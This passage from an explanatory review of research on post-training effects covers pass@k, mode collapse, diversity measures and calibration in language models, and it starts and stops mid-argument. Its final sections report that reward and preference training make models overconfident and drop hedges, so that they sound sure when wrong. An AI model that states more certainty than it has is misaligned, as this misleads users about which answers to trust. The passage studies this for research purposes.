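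Reduced randomness explains only part of the result. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

A model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Pass@256 therefore measures whether a model solves a problem within 256 attempts, and the trained models may still be able to solve some of the problems they seemed to lose, but less often.

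Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this training adds so little at large k. The usual method samples several attempts at a problem and compares each one's reward r with the group's average m, using the standard deviation s and a tiny constant ε:

advantage = (r − m) / (s + ε)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely, so it can strengthen solutions that the model already finds sometimes. If every attempt at a problem fails, however, every r and m is zero, which makes every advantage zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

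Cai and colleagues then gave the models a few teacher-written solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, followed by more reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The narrowing is therefore avoidable, at least with outside help. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k. The 0.5-point average loss from ordinary reinforcement learning is much smaller than the Minerva gap, and at least three of Cai and colleagues' five starting models had already gone through post-training.

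### Where pass@k fails to detect a change

Pass@k depends only on how often a model is right. Two models that solve a problem in half their attempts have the same pass@k, even if one repeats a single correct solution and the other produces ten different ones. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters in practice.

They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, and trained copies of it on 1,500 school mathematics problems in two ways. One was reinforcement learning of the kind just described. The other sampled eight attempts at each problem, kept the shortest correct one and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. They ran each method three times and tested the resulting models on 100 new problems, with 32 samples per problem.

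| | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on shortest correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Change in entropy of answers (nats) | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Change in entropy per token (nats) | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Pass@1 after training | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 after training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 after training | 96.9% | 97.2% |

All three measures of variety fell in every reinforcement-learning run and rose in every fine-tuning run. Adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning made little difference. Pass@8 and pass@32 showed no clear difference between the methods. Only pass@1 did, and a leaderboard based on it would rank the model with less varied correct solutions higher.

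Part of the difference in variety comes from accuracy. Each problem has one correct answer, so a model that is wrong more often has more chances to produce different answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap shrank to between 2% and 3%. But correct solutions were also less varied after reinforcement learning, with a 15% lower share of distinct three-word sequences, or 14% lower when the team cut all solutions to the same length.

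On 100 harder competition problems, reinforcement learning was clearly ahead at one and two attempts, but from four attempts on, the difference was within the range of chance. No model reached 67% on these problems even with 16 attempts, so the result isn't simply due to the problems being too easy.

On the school problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by about 5 points over the starting model. On the hard problems, the starting model scored above both trained versions at every k, so the better of the two had only declined less. Fine-tuning lowered scores by 3 to 3.5 points at up to four attempts. The estimated loss from reinforcement learning grew from 0.7 points at one attempt to 3.7 at sixteen, though none of these losses was statistically significant. Rath and colleagues call the decline on hard problems consistent with an alignment tax, but the training had nothing to do with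 safety, and they don't claim that reduced variety caused the decline.

The study tested one small model, only on mathematics. Its comparison of correct solutions uses two runs per method because a software error overwrote the data from the third. With 100 problems, the study could have missed differences of 2 or 3 points at pass@8 and pass@32. Rath and colleagues note that a 2026 study led by Jeonghye Kim found the opposite effect in two larger reasoning models, whose entropy increased under the same kind of reinforcement learning.

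## Mode collapse and the measurement of diversity

Rath and colleagues showed that two models can have the same pass@k and still differ in how varied their correct solutions are. Variety is harder to measure than accuracy because replies can differ in wording, subject or claims, and training can change one of these without changing the others.

### What mode collapse is

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that is asked five times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" and answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. This is mode collapse, because plenty of other coffee jokes would be acceptable. According to *PRISM* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, repeated samples tend to be similar, so in practice drawing more of them rarely turns up an unusual but better answer.

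Whether a model has collapsed depends on how much variety it ought to have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with a target distribution and calls it collapsed if its outputs resemble one another more than the target's do. By the same comparison, some models are too varied. Supervised fine-tuning could bring models closer to the target whether they began with too little variety or too much. A fall in variety after training may therefore be an improvement if the original model was more varied than the target.

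Mode collapse differs from a low sampling temperature, which a user can reset and which keeps a model's answers in the same order of likelihood. Training may change that order, for example by making the base model's third most likely answer the most likely one.

When only one answer is right, a model should give it every time, so repetition is not always mode collapse. The answers of a collapsed model can be right or wrong. It might repeat the same valid proof or the same misconception sixteen times.

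### The dispute about RLHF

The phrase "mode collapse" first described a common failure of generative adversarial networks. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, popularized it for language models. Janus asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, "are bugs real?" Even at a temperature of 1, the model kept replying, in nearly the same words, that the question had no single answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. The original GPT-3 gave varied replies.

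Janus then tried to undo the effect by raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense without becoming usefully varied. In another test, Janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. One edit inserted the claim that people who believe in bugs are mistaking shadows for substance. The model's continuation fitted the new claim but ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus called such endings attractors and had found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

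The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not collapse on Janus's first request for a random number. Across several such prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the trained models. The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, limits the loss of entropy.

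Commenters objected that the entropy of a single token can miss similarity between whole texts. They pointed to an anecdote in Janus's post about a model that OpenAI had accidentally overtrained to write positive text. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended at a wedding party. The route to the wedding could vary widely, so the entropy at each token might look normal. The follow-up's author had tried to compare whole completions by computer but gave up because the software rated similar ones as very different.

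Researchers therefore began to separate variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, measured both at each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected them differently.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Training can narrow a model's outputs because of its objective, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. Zhang and colleagues add a cause that lies in the data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

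r(y) = u(y) + α log a(y)

Here u(y) is how good the reply really is, a(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of training gives

p\*(y) ∝ a(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( u(y)/β )

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, and Smokey rises to 73%, just as it did when the temperature was halved. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5 and Smokey rises to 97%, even though raters prefer the name only because it is common.

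Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated replies. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. On average, raters judged the reply that was more probable under a base model to be more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

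But two equally correct replies may differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer reply may also be more probable, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for better writing. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply, so an α of 0.57 doesn't directly give the amount of sharpening.

The theory also predicts that, among equally good replies, a collapsed model will favour the one the base model favoured. That fits the coffee joke if the mugging joke was already the base model's most common, but it doesn't fit Janus's observation that text-davinci-002's favourite numbers were mostly unrelated to the base model's. Typicality bias is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

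Developers now often use AI models as raters, and a model that has learned to write conventionally might also rate conventional writing higher. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of post-training. The model from each stage wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. Post-training made the stories more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning.

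The models changed much less as judges. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although with only ten prompts the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. However, when asked which text was "more creative", none of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. They all reliably preferred the story when asked which text was better.

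### Four measures on three replies

Suppose a model answers the question "Is coffee healthy?" three times:

- A: "Coffee is good for you."
- B: "Coffee is bad for you."
- C: "Drinking it benefits your health."

Suppose a model gives three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. A and B disagree but share most of their words. A and C agree but have no words in common. The diversity of this set depends on whether an evaluator measures differences in wording or in meaning.

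Lexical diversity is variety of wording. A common measure counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens, and divides by the number of distinct ones expected from random draws:

U / ( V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N) )

U is the number of distinct n-grams, N the total number, and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator corrects for length, because a long text will inevitably repeat some words, but for texts this short the denominator is almost equal to N. The three replies contain 15 words, 11 of them distinct, so the score for single words is 0.73. Averaging the scores for runs of one to five words gives 0.91.

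Embedding-based diversity is meant to measure variety of meaning. A second network turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of replies. Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so a statement and its opposite can have similar embeddings.

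For logical diversity, a classifier estimates the probability that one reply implies another and the probability that the first contradicts the second. Subtracting the contradiction probability from the implication probability gives a value for each pair, and the diversity score is one minus the average of these values. The score is near 0 if the replies all imply one another, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions dominate.

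The cosines and logical scores below are invented.

| | Words in common | Cosine | Implication minus contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| A and C | none | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B and C | none | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Diversity of the set | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.30 |

Replies A and B are the most alike in wording and embedding, but A and C are the most alike in logical content, and the replies cannot all be true. A model that stopped giving reply B would lose the only dissenting answer, yet its embedding-based diversity score would rise slightly, from 0.37 to 0.40.

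The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different replies. The evaluator puts the cosines into a square table, with 1s on the diagonal, divides every entry by the number of replies, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation is shared among independent directions. The score is

exp( −Σ λ log λ )

The Vendi score is 1 for three identical replies, which have a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1, and 3 for three completely unrelated replies, which have three eigenvalues of ⅓. The coffee replies have eigenvalues of 0.76, 0.18 and 0.06, which give a score of 2.0. The Vendi score here uses the same cosines as the embedding measure, so it misses the same thing about A and B, and agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

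### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies all four measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. It covers 13 copies, each with 7 billion parameters, from the base model and three lines of post-training that start from it.

The Think line produces reasoning models. Its training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers without a KL penalty. The Instruct line produces models that answer directly. It went through the same three kinds of training, but its fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model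 to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, which covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers, without the reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding-based diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 sets.

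| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of variety happened at the first stage, while a large share of the Instruct models' loss happened at the second. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two teachers with similar training write similar solutions, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow range of answers. Preference optimisation then had little variety left to remove from the Think models.

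The 62% for Instruct needs careful interpretation, however, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. Instruct fine-tuning therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62%. This fits the view that broad data preserve variety, but the two data sets also differed in other ways, and retraining a collapsed model is not the same as fine-tuning a base model.

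Results on some tasks differed greatly from the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, preference optimisation raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept an average of 99% of the base model's diversity, compared with 88% for those rewarded for working code.

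Story writing shows the measures moving in opposite directions:

| Stories | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Embedding-based diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Vendi score, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Preferred to the base model's stories | – | 97% | 97% | 50% |

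After post-training, the models wrote stories that were more varied in wording but more similar in content. Word variety also rose in the finished Think model on nine of the other 14 tasks, though it fell on GSM8K and on two of the three programming tasks. Part of the rise may come from the base model repeating itself within a reply. The lexical measure counts this repetition as well as repetition between replies, so a base model that gets stuck in a loop scores low even if its sixteen stories have nothing in common.

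The last row makes it harder to claim that training damaged the model, because the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, overwhelmingly preferred the more uniform stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini's results give reason for caution about AI judges of fiction, although they tested much smaller models. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but wrote no better stories than the base model, and they solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

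All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. For the base model, the developers recommend 1.0 with a stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens. At those settings, its embedding-based diversity was about 0.37, compared with 0.32 in the main experiment, so the shared temperature made the collapse look slightly smaller than it would at the recommended settings. This check covered only the base model and doesn't show how much more varied the post-trained models' outputs would be at 1.0.

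Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning before the answer made the Think models' outputs less diverse. They made the models answer immediately and concluded that diversity did not recover. That holds for most of the tasks, but on all three summarisation tasks, their figures show embedding-based diversity roughly doubling in the finished Think model. Its summaries also became much worse, so the added diversity may have come mostly from bad summaries. On news articles, the judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%.

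Other studies place the loss at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it. After alignment, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, all replies to the same question had the same meaning. By contrast, the stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study became more predictable mainly at supervised fine-tuning. These results are compatible if the variety lost at each stage depends on the data used there and on how much variety remained before it.

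None of these comparisons isolates safety training. The Olmo study's team came close in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), where they trained base models separately for summarisation, helpful answers and safety. When the training data treated a larger model's replies as the preferred ones, an Olmo model's share of safe replies rose from 36% to over 99% in several runs. The same kind of data caused mode collapse in summaries. But the team measured diversity only for summarisation, so the study doesn't show how the safety training affected diversity.

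### Removed errors and narrower answers

A model can look less varied partly because it makes fewer mistakes, as in Rath and colleagues' experiment. To separate this effect from a narrower range of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding-based diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 replies and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls as much among the correct replies as among all of them, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers, but if it falls only when incorrect replies are included, training has mainly removed errors.

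Two tasks gave contrasting results. IFEval tests whether replies obey checkable instructions about format, and MBPP consists of short programming problems in Python.

| | Base | Think | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all replies | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.153 |
| IFEval, correct replies | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| MBPP, all replies | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| MBPP, correct replies | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.132 |

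On IFEval, nearly all the lost variety was also lost among correct replies. On MBPP, a good part of the loss came from wrong programs disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues report that genuine narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval and 38% on MBPP, but dividing the fall among correct replies by the total fall in the table gives about 95% and 65%. IFEval has the larger share either way, though by the second calculation narrowing also accounts for most of the loss on MBPP. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the reported share was below 10%.

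The contrast probably arises because the two tasks define errors differently. A reply that breaks a formatting rule can have the same content as one that follows it, so removing the failures hardly changes the average distance between replies. A failed program may do something quite different from a working one, so removing failed programs can change the average more.

The method is weak when the models differ greatly in accuracy, because it can measure variety among correct replies only on problems where a model gave at least two correct replies. The base model was right in only 19% of its MBPP samples, so its figure leaves out many problems that the Think model's figure includes. If the harder problems allow fewer solutions, some of the apparent narrowing comes from comparing different problems. Using only the problems that both models solved at least twice would put both figures on the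 same set of problems.

Variety among correct answers is useful when software samples several answers and keeps the most common one, a method called majority voting. On the algebra problems in MATH-Algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model, when it had to answer without reasoning, each got about 49% right with a single answer. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. With its reasoning restored, the Think model gained only 0.4 points from voting on GSM8K, because it was already right 93% of the time and its answers were nearly identical.

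Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so slightly for almost every model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. Drawing more samples does little to correct a model that has collapsed onto a wrong answer.

### Counting distinct good answers

Suppose someone asks a base model ten times how to get candle wax off a tablecloth. Two replies describe two different usable methods, and the other eight are forum chatter, adverts and unfinished sentences. After post-training, all ten replies are usable and start the same way. Five suggest ironing the cloth under paper, three suggest freezing the wax and scraping it off, one suggests boiling water and one suggests a solvent.

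The samples now look more alike, and an embedding measure would probably show a large fall in diversity. Yet the user gets four distinct valid answers instead of two. Among the valid answers alone, repetition has increased. The two valid replies before training used different methods, while 13 of the 45 possible pairs after training repeat a method.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting distinct valid outputs:

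number of distinct valid outputs / number of samples

In the example, the score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Shypula and colleagues call this score effective semantic diversity. For their main tests, they wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the inputs, however different their code looked. These rules avoid the need for embeddings or an AI judge, but under them a trivial program counts as valid.

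Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per task from base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They also sampled stories for 100 writing prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to score quality and similarity. The table gives effect sizes, which are differences divided by the typical spread of the scores. Positive numbers mean the preference-tuned models scored higher, and the paper counts effects above 0.8 or below −0.8 as large.

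| Preference-tuned models compared with | Distinct good outputs | Dissimilarity, ignoring quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, programs | 1.29 | −2.29 |
| Supervised fine-tuned models, programs | 0.77 | −1.86 |
| Base models, stories | 1.53 | −4.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuned models, stories | 1.54 | −2.39 |

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than fine-tuned models because they produced many more valid programs in total. Among the valid programs, those from the preference-tuned models were more repetitive, with an effect size of −1.31.

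These results depend partly on how the score combines quality and variety. The main comparisons used a version that scores pairs of outputs instead of counting distinct ones. As Shypula and colleagues define it for programs, a working program paired with a broken one counts as a different pair. Five identical working programs and five broken ones would score 0.56, although only one distinct program works. For stories, the score multiplies dissimilarity by the quality of both stories, so better writing can outweigh a large loss of variety. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.9 score 0.14, while two with a quality of 0.8 and a dissimilarity of 0.5 score 0.32.

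Which model is more useful also depends on the number of samples. In the candle-wax example, the post-trained model is better for a user who wants a few good ideas. But suppose that a fifth of the base model's replies are usable and that it can produce 30 methods, while the post-trained model can still produce only four. After a thousand samples, the base model may have produced most of the 30, while the post-trained model will still have produced only four. Yue and colleagues found a similar reversal in pass@k for mathematics. Shypula and colleagues stopped at 32 samples and call for more work to test whether some models run out of new programs sooner than others.

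Their findings are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, because post-training can reduce the variety among good answers and still increase the number of different good answers in a small sample. The loss of variety matters to someone who needs a wide range of answers and can sort through bad ones, while the increase matters to someone who will read only ten.

### Sameness that the usual measures miss

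Some developers try to protect variety during post-training by rewarding outputs that differ from one another. They usually check the result with lexical or embedding-based measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 paper, looked instead at the emotional arc of stories (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed, even after training with methods meant to preserve it. A preliminary diagnosis was that raters' choices contain slight, unstated preferences for certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

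A model could write a hundred stories with different settings, characters and plots that all open with the weather and move from grief to quiet hope. They would score as diverse on an embedding measure because their subjects differ, but a reader would notice the sameness after three or four. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) finds that post-training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in fiction. It also makes a related objection to the usual diversity measures, which is that distances between words or embeddings do not specify which properties of a story are worth preserving.

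Comparing replies to one prompt at a time misses repetition across prompts. A model might give ten different plots for a story about a lighthouse and the same ten plots, with new scenery, for a story about a bakery. Its diversity score on each prompt would be high, but someone using it to write a collection of stories would soon run out of new plots. To detect this, an evaluator would also have to compare replies to different prompts.

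### When less variety is a loss

Safety training is meant to remove some of a model's variety. When a model learns to decline requests for bomb-making instructions in much the same words each time, measures of diversity fall, as its developers intended. The scores would fall just as much if the model declined as uniformly to explain what gives fireworks their colours, but users would then lose useful answers.

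The filter that Karouzos and colleagues used for correct answers could help separate these cases. They did not apply it to safety, but an evaluator could discard the base model's forbidden replies and measure the diversity of the rest. For the question about bleach and ammonia, this lowers the base model's entropy from 1.14 nats to 0.90. A safety-trained model at 0.90 nats would therefore have lost no more variety than the filter removes. One that always refused would have an entropy of zero. If the harmful reply had made up 90% of the base model's answers, removing it would have increased the entropy, so a safety-trained model could match the base model's original entropy and still have lost variety among acceptable replies.

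When diversity falls below that of the filtered distribution, the fall is a loss if the missing replies were good and differed in a way that someone needs. Losing the first aid advice therefore counts as a loss, while losing a second phrasing of the same warning would not. If a mathematics problem has one right answer, most users lose nothing when a model settles on a single valid solution, though this makes voting less useful and may leave fewer approaches to try on a harder problem.

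On questions of value, the scores are often not enough to determine which views a model still expresses. In conversations about contested topics, the finished Think model lost 78% of the base model's embedding-based diversity, yet its replies still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or being incoherent. The Instruct model's logical score fell just below 1, but that doesn't show whose opinions had disappeared. Finding that out would require a list of the positions people hold on each topic and a count of how many the model still expresses.

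## Calibration after fine-tuning

A loss of variety in a model's outputs can also hide its uncertainty. When repeated samples disagree, a user can take the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If the samples always agree, the user gets no such sign, even when the answer is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

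ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Model A gives a confidence of 99% on easy questions and 85% on hard ones, while model B gives 95% on every question. Both are overconfident, and an evaluator who knows the right answers can correct both with a fixed adjustment. Model A's 99% becomes 90% and its 85% becomes 50%. Model B's 95% becomes 70%, its average accuracy.

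| | A | A, adjusted | B | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on easy questions | 99% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Confidence on hard questions | 85% | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the adjustment both models have an ECE of zero, but only model A's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

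Real models also produce ties like model B's. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Adjusting the scores can lower that confidence, but it cannot show which of those answers are doubtful.

### Three sources of confidence

To estimate how confident a model is that a village built its bridge in 1887, an evaluator can read the probability that the model gives to "1887", ask the model how sure it is, or sample many answers and count how many give 1887.

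Reading the answer's probability works well for multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model a proposed answer and reads the probability the model gives to "true". Agreement among samples is useful for open questions, because the evaluator can count "1887" and "They built it in 1887" as the same answer. Stated confidence is the only one of these three measures that an ordinary user sees, and it is itself text that post-training shapes.

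Post-training can affect a model's probabilities and the confidence of its wording differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that raising the temperature, which spreads out the probabilities, did not make the wording more cautious. Even at the highest temperature, models were still more likely to use emphatic phrases than hedging ones.

### Before and after post-training

In early work at Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

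In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. It looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. On a question with two options, that setting lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 85% to 67%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not fix.

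OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration declined after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that result as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when it raises accuracy.

One temperature may not suit every answer. For example, it could not fully correct model A, because no finite temperature turns an 85% preference into 50%. Xie, Chen and colleagues (*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, 2024) found that the shift after RLHF varied, so they developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. The method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

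A newer paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. It tests six base models on MMLU, then their post-trained versions with and without the special markers that format text as a chat. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.13. The chat format added another 0.03 to ECE. The table shows four of the models.

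| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The post-trained Gemma model was wrong on about 42% of the questions, so an ECE of 0.42 is roughly what it would get if it were certain of every answer. The size of the effect varies so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training.

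### Why training on rewards produces overconfidence

Pretraining encourages calibration because a miscalibrated model predicts text worse than it could. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a group of two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability to 60%. A reward for correct answers pushes the other way:

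| Probability of the preferred answer | Expected loss (nats) | Expected share of correct samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 52% |
| 70% | 0.696 | 54% |
| 100% | infinite | 60% |

The loss is lowest when the model is calibrated, while the reward is highest when it always gives the preferred answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop this argument for whole answers. They prove that a model is calibrated on groups of answers with the same meaning exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in its top group would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds adjustments that reduce loss if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Their theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training.

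To test this, they drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version trained with direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning tended to produce calibrated confidence and reward-based methods tended to produce overconfidence.

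Reasoning before answering complicates comparisons of calibration between base and post-trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. The models' most common answer was almost always right, but many sampled answers differed from it. If only the post-trained model reasons in a study, a difference in calibration could therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training.

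Preference training can also affect the wording of answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared scores from a reward model with how often people relied on the same kinds of statement:

| Wording | Share of the time people relied on it | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 10% | −1.86 |

This reward model strongly favoured plain statements over emphatic ones, so training on its scores would discourage emphatic claims of certainty as well as hedging. But people relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones, so a model that learned to drop its hedges would sound sure even if it never said it was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) for the finding that reward models often favour highly confident answers whether or not they are correct.

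*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, attributes this to raters, who often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. Benchmarks also reward guessing, since most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

### Rewarding accurate confidence

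Overconfidence is avoidable if the reward depends on confidence as well as correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give an answer and a confidence q, and scores the confidence with a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an accurate probability. With the Brier score, the reward can be 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

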